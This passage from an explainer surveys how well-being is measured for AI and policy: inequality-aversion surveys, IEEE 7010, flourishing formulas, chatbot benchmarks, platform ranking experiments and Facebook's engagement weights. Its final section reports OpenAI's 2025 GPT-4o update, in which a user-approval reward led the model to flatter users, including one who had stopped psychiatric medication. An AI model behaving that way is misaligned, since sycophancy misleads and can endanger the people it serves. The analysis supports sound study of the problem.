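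If $p$ is the share of losers at which someone can't decide whether to accept a gamble, the loss matters to that person $(1-p)/p$ times as much as the gain. Someone who simply adds up scores would accept any share under a half when the gain and the loss are the same size, so their ratio is 1. When the choice was between a life of about 6 for everyone and a mix of 8s and 4s, the typical respondent refused the mix if one person in five would get a 4, although the average would have risen to 7.2, and accepted it if one in ten would. The ratio for that choice was 6.1. Across all the gambles that didn't involve death, Cooper and colleagues found a median ratio of 4.0 for society and 2.2 for people's own lives. Almost three-quarters of respondents were more cautious for society than for themselves.

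With a ratio of 4, if going from 2 to 4 is worth 100, going from 4 to 6 is worth 25, from 6 to 8 about 6, and from 8 to 10 less than 2. Layard and Oparina make this comparison and report that their own respondents valued the last step at over 50. Other ways of averaging the gambles raise the last step's value from less than 2 to almost 13. In the isoelastic formula, those two values correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 3.5 and 1.8 respectively.

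Cooper and colleagues also calculated what score, if everyone had it, would be as good as Britain's actual spread of scores, which averages 7.45. For the median respondent it was 5.69, a sacrifice of almost 1.8 points in the average. People tend to overweight small probabilities, and a standard correction for this reduces the largest sacrifice in the results to 0.74 points. However, nobody has tested the correction at probabilities as small as some of those in the survey.

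### Politics and AI

The gamblers' aversion to inequality had almost no relation to their politics (a correlation of −0.05), though with about 270 usable answers, a weak link of up to about 0.17 remains possible. *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005), an earlier study of income, found left-wing voters more averse to inequality than others. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about satisfaction bring out less party loyalty because they are further from familiar arguments over money.

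In a 2025 preprint, Cooper and colleagues write that an AI system deciding for large populations should be more cautious than one that maximizes the average, and that designers may have less need to allow for ideological differences. They add that no system that needs such numbers should run without human supervision, now or perhaps ever, and that rights should hold regardless of the totals.

The point about ideology is the weakest. The middle half of respondents had ratios from 1.8 to 13.7, so people disagreed widely about how much inequality to accept. Party labels don't predict who is on which side, which makes the disagreement harder to see but doesn't settle it. The advice to be cautious also assumes that people's caution is a value worth following. If people are cautious partly because they misjudge small probabilities, a system that copied their caution would copy the mistake. Cooper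 and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of whether to follow that caution would drastically change what a system recommends.

### Why the two methods disagree

Layard and Oparina asked only about gains, whereas the gambles leave some people worse off. Many respondents may object to causing a loss whether or not it makes society less equal. A gambler also has to consider being among the losers, but that can't be the whole explanation, since most respondents were more careful with society's lives than with their own.

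How people give their answers also matters. To value the top step at 2 out of 100 with a slider, a respondent has to drag it almost to the bottom, just below the sliders for similar steps. A respondent choosing between gambles can arrive at the same value through a few moderate refusals whose effects multiply.

In *Specific egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) asked English adults how far they agreed that reducing inequality matters more than raising the total, and which society they would pick for an imaginary grandchild whose place in it they didn't know. The grandchild question showed stronger aversion to inequality, and people who disliked risk were more averse to inequality. But Costa-Font and Cowell scored agreement from 0 to 1, so that method could never have shown an aversion of 2.

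An estimate of inequality aversion from one field can't simply be applied to another. *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* reports a median parameter of 10.95 from 246 people. In health, where the poorest and richest fifths of people differ by a modest proportion, this means valuing gains to the poorest fifth six to seven times as highly as gains to the richest. On a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale, the same parameter would put raising one person from 2 to 3 ahead of raising a million people from 8 to 9.

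The choice of method doesn't always matter. Both British studies favour the 80 people at the bottom over the 100 near the top. But if the second programme could reach only 20 people at the bottom, Layard and Oparina's weights would favour the 100, while Cooper and colleagues' weights would favour the 20. The direct question seems the better guide when a service divides up extra help and nobody loses. The gambles are more relevant to a reform that will leave some people worse off. British officials may face this choice more often now, because the new Green Book encourages them more strongly to weight gains by who receives them, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*.

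### Whose scores count

The isoelastic function treats everyone in the sum alike, so swapping two people's scores does not change the total. Some people do not accept even this. In *Determining the parameters in social welfare function using stated preference data*, a 2010 study of health, respondents' answers depended on which groups the inequality was between. The function also does not specify who should be included in the sum, and neither British survey covered this question.

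Nobody can survey future people, and governments weight their interests with a discount rate. HM Treasury uses 3.5 percent a year, falling to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75, and counts nothing beyond 125 years. According to the *Findings and Recommendations* of the Green Book Discount Rate Review, the 3.5 percent consists of 2 points for expected growth in consumption, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and 0.5 for pure impatience. The growth allowance makes sense for money, because a pound matters less to richer people, but a point of life satisfaction doesn't lose value in that way.

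| What the discount rate includes | Value today of one point in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Growth, catastrophe and impatience | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe and impatience | 0.23 |
| Catastrophe only | 0.37 |

Officials revising the guidance for transport projects wrote in *Forthcoming change* that impatience is "difficult to defend" when a project affects people not yet born. The research centre CETEx wants the Treasury to set the rate for impatience to zero.

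**Population size.** A total rises whenever someone with a positive score joins the population, whereas an average falls if the newcomer's score is below it. Inequality aversion makes totals behave oddly when population size varies. In a plain sum, it takes 9,000 people at 1 to match 1,000 people at 9, but if we add the square roots of the scores, it takes only 3,000. When $\alpha$ is above 1, every term in the formula is negative, so an extra person lowers the total even with a score of 10. The formula works for comparing outcomes for a fixed group of people, but a program that could affect how many people exist would need a different one.

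The gambles that involved death cast doubt on a zero point of 2. In a scenario where everyone was living the life rated 2, the typical respondent refused a policy that would have raised most people to 4 but killed one in ten. These gambles don't settle where the zero point should be, because losing a life differs from never starting one.

The Treasury's *Impact on households* covers only people living in the UK. In the Happier Lives Institute's ranking, Friendship Bench's work abroad produces about 400 times as many WELLBYs per dollar as the British programme in last place. A program that maximized WELLBYs regardless of where people live would send much of a domestic budget abroad.

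**Children.** Both British studies questioned adults, and Bhutan's survey starts at 15. Small children can't rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. If a program counts only the people who can answer, the value it assigns to a nursery place will include any increase in the parents' satisfaction, but no benefit to the child until the child is old enough to be surveyed.

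## What do standards and proposals ask AI developers to measure?

Deciding whose well-being counts is also the first step in IEEE 7010-2020, the first international standard for assessing how AI affects well-being. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, published it in May 2020. It covers everyone a system affects or might affect, including people who don't use the system. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which makes recommendations rather than setting the requirements found in a full standard, and adopting it is voluntary.

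### IEEE 7010, step by step

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure, which they helped write, in *IEEE 7010*. A hypothetical company that wants to run self-driving taxis in a city of 500,000 people would go through the procedure's five activities as follows.

The company describes the system, the need it meets, its intended and unintended users, the other people it could affect, and the likely benefits and harms. It then interviews those people or holds focus groups to ask what effects they expect. For a passenger transport system, they include taxi drivers, cyclists and residents as well as passengers. In Schiff and colleagues' own example, a company selling software to schools should talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators.

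**Choosing indicators.** The company then builds a dashboard. The standard sorts indicators into twelve domains: affect (people's moods and feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each domain, it gives sample indicators taken from established well-being measures. The taxi company might choose these.

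| Domain | Possible indicator | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | Life satisfaction from 0 to 10 | Survey of passengers, taxi drivers and other residents |
| Work | Employment and weekly hours | Survey of taxi drivers |
| Health | Road injuries | Hospital and police records |
| Environment | Soot in the air on main roads | City monitoring stations |
| Community | How often people who can't drive see friends | Survey of residents |

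For each indicator, the company records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes it made. Changes are often necessary because many established indicators describe whole countries, but results from a reworded survey question are no longer comparable with the official statistics.

**Collecting data.** The company surveys people the service reaches and similar people it doesn't, before the launch and repeatedly afterwards. The choice of groups matters because a citywide average can hide a large loss within one group. Suppose 2,000 taxi drivers lose their work and their life satisfaction falls by 0.8 points, about the gap between unemployed and full-time workers in Gallup's American interviews. The city's average would fall by 0.003 points, far too little for a survey to detect. But surveying about 100 of those drivers, and 100 in a similar city without the service,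 would probably reveal the loss. This comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because the two cities may differ in other ways. Under the standard, that difficulty is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it.

The company uses its findings to improve the product, but the standard leaves most decisions to the company. If 100,000 passengers each gained 0.05 points, their total gain would be 5,000 points, compared with the drivers' loss of 1,600. The company could expand the service, slow it down or pay for retraining, and any of these would comply with the standard.

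**Repeating the assessment.** The company refines its dashboard and its surveys over time. It can publish the results, but it doesn't have to.

Assessments like this can require sensitive data, such as health readings or facial expressions. IEEE 7010 sets no data protection rules of its own and refers companies to laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the standard. Schiff and colleagues knew of no cases in 2020, when it was new. *IEEE 7010-2020*, the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, still listed no use cases in May 2026. A company could use the standard without telling the OECD, but the lack of listed cases doesn't suggest wide adoption. IEEE lists the standard as active, with no revision under way. IEEE standards become inactive after ten years without a revision, which for this one would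 be in 2030. A separate group, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, plans to write practical guides, recommend indicators and run pilot projects, and may propose extensions to the standard.

### Official principles and Bhutan's AI strategy

Governments adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019. The first, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, urges the people who build and run AI systems to pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, but it does not include a statistic for measuring well-being. In June 2026 the OECD's well-being centre held a webinar on how to define AI capabilities, align them with well-being and measure their effects.

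The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 and 2020, has seven requirements, including societal and environmental well-being. For that requirement, developers answer questions about their system's effects on the environment, work and democracy. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course built around the seven requirements. In early sessions, participants had difficulty telling which requirement an ethical problem fell under. Prégent and Grinbaum treat their checklist as a way to start a discussion, partly because critics fear that teams will tick the boxes and assume they have complied. Answering such questions can alert a developer to a harm, but it doesn't show how large the harm is or when it becomes unacceptable.

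In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) compares 32 AI governance frameworks and reports that none sets an enforceable numerical threshold for economic and social stability. He points out that a company can comply with the EU's AI Act while eliminating thousands of jobs. Kandasamy has an interest in finding this gap, since he proposes his own formula to fill it, but the OECD principle and the EU list do lack such a threshold.

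Bhutan already has a Gross National Happiness (GNH) index and a national survey. The *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (GovTech Agency, 2025) includes "GNH-Centric Design" as a guiding principle, which gives priority to AI that contributes to the economy, culture, environment and good governance. The strategy covers eight areas, including farming, tourism and software for Dzongkha, the national language.

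The monitoring section, however, has no measure of happiness, and it mentions neither the Gross National Happiness index nor the survey behind it. Government agencies put the planned actions into their annual work plans, with performance indicators and deadlines, and the government reviews the whole strategy after five years. Bhutan will therefore be able to report whether it built the systems it planned, but not whether they improved people's lives. Elsewhere, the strategy sets a goal of reaching the fourth level of an AI maturity scale from the consulting firm Gartner, at which organisations use AI widely and with "measurable business value".

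The next national survey could ask which AI services people use, though young people in towns would probably use them more and differ from other respondents in many ways. Introducing a service district by district, in random order, would give better evidence of its effects.

### Return on Flourishing

Two proposals from 2026 go further and define formulas that a program could maximize. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want human flourishing to be a primary success criterion for AI. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen at the consulting firm WTW. Their measure $F$ is a weighted average of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. An intervention's Return on Flourishing is the change in $F$ divided by the resources invested:

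$$\text{RoF} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}.$$

Ruan and colleagues leave the weights to be set through public deliberation, and say that nobody has calibrated them or tried the method in the field. They combine survey answers with records that companies and governments already hold, because surveys are too slow and costly for firms that are adopting AI quickly. The records can be ambiguous. Sickness absence, for example, may rise because staff are ill more often or because they have better access to sick leave. The indicators of good relationships include divorce rates, but a low rate can mean happy marriages or wives who can't afford to leave.

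The formula above compares $F$ before and after AI adoption, so its result includes changes that AI didn't cause. Suppose $F$ rises from 60 to 63 in departments that adopt an AI system and from 60 to 64 in similar departments that don't. The formula shows a gain of 3 points, although $F$ would probably have been 1 point higher without the system. Ruan and colleagues do call for a comparison group in their text.

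They also propose adding flourishing to what an AI system maximizes:

$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F,$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, engagement or output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The result depends on the units. Suppose product A earns $3 million with an $F$ of 0.6, product B earns $2.9 million with an $F$ of 0.8, and both weights are 1. With profit in millions, B wins by 3.7 to 3.6. With profit in thousands, A wins by 3,000.6 to 2,900.8. Any developer using this formula would therefore have to decide how much profit a point of flourishing is worth, which the paper doesn't do.

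Their rule for approving an AI system is more cautious. It requires a positive return, no dimension below an agreed threshold, no unacceptable loss for any group, a result that holds under other reasonable weights and methods, and no feasible alternative that does better. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but staff report less autonomy, security and meaning in their work, so the company has to redesign the system before expanding it.

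The requirement about weights needs to be limited to a certain range of weights. If it covered every possible set, a system that harmed any dimension would fail, because all the weight could go to that dimension. Ruan and colleagues don't say how wide the range should be. They also say that the method is not a ready-made reward function for AI, which is in tension with the formula for $R$.

### The Human Utility Factor

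Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes a score for whole economies that regulators could use to limit automation. It multiplies three components:

$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E.$$

Agency ($A$) combines the share of people with jobs, wages relative to a living-wage floor, and the share of time freed by automation that people can use for family and rest. Well-being ($W$) compares people's family and rest time with what they had before automation. Economic stability ($E$) is output per person, adjusted for inequality and employment. Life satisfaction isn't included, so loneliness affects the score only if it changes how people spend their time.

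Some parameters come from published research, and Kandasamy chose others. He gives family and rest time equal weight and sets the living-wage floor at 85 percent of the wage before automation. People keep 10 percent of freed time in his American scenario, 70 percent in the Canadian one and 100 percent in the Nordic one. He caps the productivity gain at 0.066, or 6.6 percent, citing an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, but his introduction gives that estimate as 0.66 percent.

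In Kandasamy's formula, doubling $W$ makes up for halving $A$. He says that multiplying the components prevents a gain in one from making up for a loss in another, but this is true only if a component falls to zero. The first two rows below follow from his formula and published parameters, with freed time split equally between family and rest. The third comes from his simulations.

| Scenario | $A$ | $W$ | $E$ | HUF |
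|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Canadian scenario, 20 of 40 weekly hours automated | 0.72 | 1.94 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| American scenario, learning agents | 0.65–0.75 | 2.0–2.4 | about 1 | 1.4–1.7 |

Kandasamy has tested the formula only in simulations of his own equations, in which software agents play the government, industry and the population. Agents programmed to seek the formula's best level of automation came within 0.2 hours a week of it, but this is not evidence about real economies. He also trained agents using only the score, without giving them the predicted optimum. In the American scenario, they automated 30 to 40 hours of the 40-hour week. The score rose because people had much more free time, even though wages fell below the living-wage floor. Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from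 the score.

The formula itself has this problem, not only the learning agents. In the Canadian scenario, its optimum is about 20 automated hours, with wages at 72 percent of their original level. In the Nordic scenario, the optimum is 29 hours, with wages at 59 percent. Both wage levels are below the 85 percent floor, so a regulator who followed the formula exactly would also approve poverty wages.

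Kandasamy also makes an error in the minimum he wants to enforce, which is the share of freed time that people must keep before any automation raises the score. The minimum depends on how fast $W$ rises, and so on how much weight free time gets. He says the weight doesn't matter because $W$ always starts at 1. With his American parameters, his formula gives a minimum of 24 percent, but solving his equations directly gives about 20 percent, and 91 percent if free time has no weight.

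### Grading chatbots' answers

Developers of chatbots can also test a model's answers before anyone uses it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, and others describe a situation and let the chatbot respond freely. Other language models, prompted to act as experts in each dimension, grade the free responses. They grade advice about money, for instance, on finances and on other dimensions they consider relevant, such as character.

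The overall score is a geometric mean, so a high score on one dimension can't fully make up for a low score on another. If a model scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh, the ordinary average would be 71 and the geometric mean 66. Among the first 28 models tested, results were weakest on faith, character and meaning.

Those low scores partly reflect the benchmark creators' views of what makes a good answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) introduces a version that grades answers from a Christian perspective and reports that models often stay neutral instead of taking a moral or religious position. A Christian user might find a neutral answer about prayer evasive, while a user of another faith, or none, might prefer it.

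Even with a perfect grader, the original benchmark would not measure effects on people. It grades single replies, so it can't show whether a user follows the advice, keeps coming back or stops calling friends. In a 2026 experiment that Ruan and colleagues describe, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with in-person contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A grader reading the chatbots' warm, supportive replies one at a time could easily have approved them all.

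A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many people are affected or for how long, so nobody can convert it into WELLBYs. Measuring the effect on a population would require randomly assigning some people to use the chatbot and others to do without it, then asking both groups about their lives. Ruan and colleagues found few studies that compare using a chatbot with not using one.

### Which are monitors, limits or targets?

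| Proposal | Use | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Monitoring | The company decides |
| OECD principle, EU list | Prompts for discussion, with no figure to monitor | Nothing specified |
| Bhutan's AI strategy | Monitoring of projects, not of happiness | Agencies can revise their plans |
| Return on Flourishing | Target, with limits on losses | The company redesigns the system before expanding it |
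| Human Utility Factor | Target, with a separate minimum for redistribution | Regulators restrict automation or require more redistribution |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Monitoring of answers | The developer decides |

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is the easiest for a developer to turn into a target, because software does the grading and can score thousands of answers without a survey. A company could train its chatbot to raise that score, but the chatbot would learn to write whatever the grading models rate highly. The surveys for IEEE 7010 take months and describe groups of people, so they are of little use for training a model on individual replies. But they could show the taxi drivers' losses, which grades for a chatbot's answers would not reveal.

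## What happened when platforms optimized for well-being measures?

Facebook and YouTube began optimizing for users' survey answers before IEEE published its standard in 2020. Both run recommender systems, software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. Their surveys asked about particular posts and videos, not life satisfaction. The answers come quickly enough to guide the software but don't show how well anyone's life is going.

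### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A platform always has more posts than it can show. For each candidate post, models trained on past behaviour predict the probability $p_k$ that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k.$$

The post with the highest score goes to the top. The models learn the probabilities from data, but employees choose the weights.

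A platform can add survey answers to the formula in the same way. It asks a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model on their answers, and adds the predicted chance of a "yes" as another $p_k$ with its own weight.

The two posts below are invented. The weights come from the point system that Facebook introduced in 2018, as the *Wall Street Journal* later published it.

| Action | Weight | Chance for a friend's holiday photos | Chance for an article mocking a political party |
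|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Other reaction, such as "angry" | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **1.55** |

The article ranks above the photos because of its comments, although far fewer people would like it. Suppose the platform also predicts survey answers, with a 30 percent chance that this user would call the photos worth seeing and a 10 percent chance for the article. The photos move ahead only if the survey's weight is above 4. At a weight of 1, the platform could truthfully say that its ranking includes users' own judgments, but the order of these posts would not change.

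A platform that removes clicks and comments from its formula still has to choose weights. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform that stops optimizing for engagement has to specify what to optimize for instead.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In a public post in December 2017, the Facebook researchers David Ginsberg and Moira Burke reviewed studies of social media and well-being. They concluded that interacting with people they care about can be good for users, while passively viewing others' posts may make them feel worse. One of their sources, a review by Philippe Verduyn and colleagues, linked passive use to envy and active use to a sense of connection.

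Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, used public statements to reconstruct what Facebook did next. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He also argued that posts from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being, according to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021). To measure the new goal, Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on the platform or elsewhere.

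The ranking software needed a signal for every post, so it predicted interactions that Facebook could record. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare was worth five, and a comment that Facebook classed as significant was worth 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected.

Well-being had thus been replaced as a target by active use, then by interactions that people call meaningful, and finally by weighted counts of comments and shares. The link between active use and well-being was already weak, and a 2022 review by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues found that most newer studies did not support it. The link between comments and meaningful contact was weaker still. The research was about interacting with people you care about, but an angry comment could count as much as a kind one.

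The company was willing to lose some use of its platform. Zuckerberg told investors that changes to video recommendations had cut time spent on Facebook by about 5 percent in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Stray reads the drop as a sign that the new goal strongly influenced what people saw. But the video changes came before the January announcement, so the figure doesn't show how the new feed ranking affected time spent.

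*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal memos showing that Facebook was motivated by both well-being and worry that people were commenting and posting less. Publishers also complained about the change. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that the most divisive content was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

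Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were adapting to the new algorithm by shifting their posts towards outrage, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased negative posts from half of its output to 80 percent. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. The shift towards outrage is an example of Goodhart's law, since comments became a worse sign of meaningful contact once publishers had a reason to provoke them.

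Data from outside the company supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. About fourteen months after the change, the tracking firm NewsWhip found that divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the findings, cautioned that this content might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that any optimization will have flaws that people exploit, which was why the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman later added that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, and the memos don't measure whether the change made users less happy or the country more divided. Backstrom's answer is less convincing, because the integrity team had found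 the problem and proposed fixes, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted some of them.

In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. According to documents described by the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and were as active as before.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube had started from the cruder assumption that longer viewing meant happier viewers. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, persuaded the company to maximize watch time instead of views. He argued that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is "by definition" happier than someone who finishes a one-minute video. Engineers looked for changes that raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent, and found about 150 of them in 2016.

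From 2015, YouTube also asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, because it had learned that people could watch for longer without having a good experience. Its engineers wrote in 2019 that their ranking system predicts both engagement (such as clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (such as likes and ratings), and that they set the balance between the two by hand.

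Goodrow explained in a 2021 blog post that YouTube surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never see a survey, and many ignore the ones they see, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered.

Suppose a viewer watches twelve minutes of a woodworking video but isn't surveyed about it. A model trained on other viewers' survey responses predicts her rating by comparing what she watched and did with what they watched and did. If it predicts a 70 percent chance that she would give the video four or five stars, the expected valued watch time is 8.4 minutes. If she watched a prank video for fifteen minutes and the predicted chance was 40 percent, the expected valued watch time would be 6 minutes.

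YouTube tests the model by holding back some of the ratings and checking how well the model predicts them. This catches errors only for the kind of people who answer surveys. If viewers who regret a late-night binge close the app without rating anything, the model will learn too little about regret.

YouTube also stopped recommending shocking tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a cooking pot, under a rule that did not use predicted ratings. Watch time fell by half a percent within three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a similar result at Facebook, where satisfaction and use of the app both went up after it sent people fewer notifications. An operator that judged either change by its first few weeks might have cancelled it.

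These are the companies' own accounts of their successes. YouTube hasn't published how much satisfaction rose, or explained why satisfaction with a video should be treated as a measure of well-being.

### Stray's proposal

Stray drew on both cases to propose that platforms be guided by established measures of community well-being, such as those in the OECD's index or IEEE 7010. At the time he worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose donors include Facebook and Google, though he received no money from either company for the paper.

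His procedure starts with deciding which community the platform is trying to benefit. The choice matters because an average over all users can hide harm to one group, as in the taxi example, and because the system can harm people who don't use it, as when a navigation app sends traffic down a quiet street. The community then helps choose a measure, which the company uses to judge the team that runs the system and, where possible, builds into the algorithm's objective. Afterwards the company checks how people were actually affected and adjusts.

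Judging a platform's team by a well-being measure can lead to changes beyond the ranking formula. For example, a manager responsible for users' well-being might decide to show posts in chronological order, which no adjustment of the formula's weights would produce.

Stray's conditions are that the company must be open about the process throughout and must keep changing the measure, because people learn to game it and the world changes. A measure that software can use week by week must also predict the long-term outcome people care about. He argues that letting users adjust their own feeds is necessary but not enough, because most people keep the default settings and choices that suit each individual can still add up to a bad result for everyone.

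Stray noted that Facebook and YouTube had both fallen short of these standards. Neither company had reported consulting the people it meant to benefit or published how its changes affected their well-being. He still took the two cases as proof that the approach was practical. The Facebook memos, which came out a year later, suggest that his standards were more important than his examples. Facebook's researchers did check the outcomes, but the results were secret, so only the company's managers could act on them.

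Stray acknowledges that the proposal also has a measurement problem. A platform can easily add a life satisfaction question to its surveys, but it would struggle to show how much of any change it caused, which requires randomized experiments.

### Experiments on ranking

Before the 2020 American election, researchers worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. They recruited people through survey invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, a random group saw posts in chronological order for three months. The researchers expected this to reduce polarization, but found no detectable effect. Removing reshares or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't reduce it either. Members of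 the team suggested, in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, that three months might be too short, or that people have too many other sources of information.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran an experiment without the platform's involvement. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, moving posts that expressed hostility towards the other party up or down. People's feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 degrees on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

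*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of alternative feed rankings so far that also measured well-being. The researchers recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and randomly assigned them to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, replaced or added posts within half a second. Posts in the normal ranking also went through the server, so that every group waited equally long.

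The table shows the effects in standard deviations. A fall in polarization is an improvement, while a fall in experience means that people reported fewer useful or meaningful moments on the platforms, or more bad ones. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
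| Promote constructive posts, demote hostile ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Swap in posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Swap in posts valued by both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The combined effect on polarization included a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. That gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change reverses roughly two and a half years of widening. On its own, the 1.5-degree figure just misses significance at the 5 percent level. Adding news reduced polarization the most but also harmed people's experience the most, so whether a platform added it would depend on which of the two measures it maximized.

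The alternative rankings also reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one for its own business.

The researchers measured well-being by asking how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.040 to 0.034 standard deviations. If life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2 points, responded in the same way, the true effect could be between a loss of 0.08 points and a gain of 0.07. A gain of 0.05 points would amount to 50,000 WELLBYs a year for a million users, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

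A large effect would be surprising, because participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension didn't work on their phones. Leaving a platform altogether also has little effect. In another of the 2020 experiments, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who gave it up for one week.

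Smitha Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter (now X) ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, which none of these experiments did. This ranking showed people fewer angry and hostile posts than Twitter's own algorithm, but it also seemed to favour posts from their own political side. Some researchers have worked with Meta employees on a Facebook ranking that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months, which they announced in WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*. Such an experiment could show whether the effect lasts.

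### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model giving absurd praise, including to someone who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the following week that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Developers train a chatbot by scoring its replies with several such signals, combining the scores, and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores highly. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

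An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 70 percent of users who rate the candid reply approve of it, against 85 percent for the flattering one. If the approval rate has the same weight as the main signal, the candid reply wins by 1.50 to 1.45. If it has twice the weight, the flattering reply wins by 2.30 to 2.20, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply 0.2 higher.

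OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the model was too flattering, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial as well as in training.

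### Why some changes went better than others

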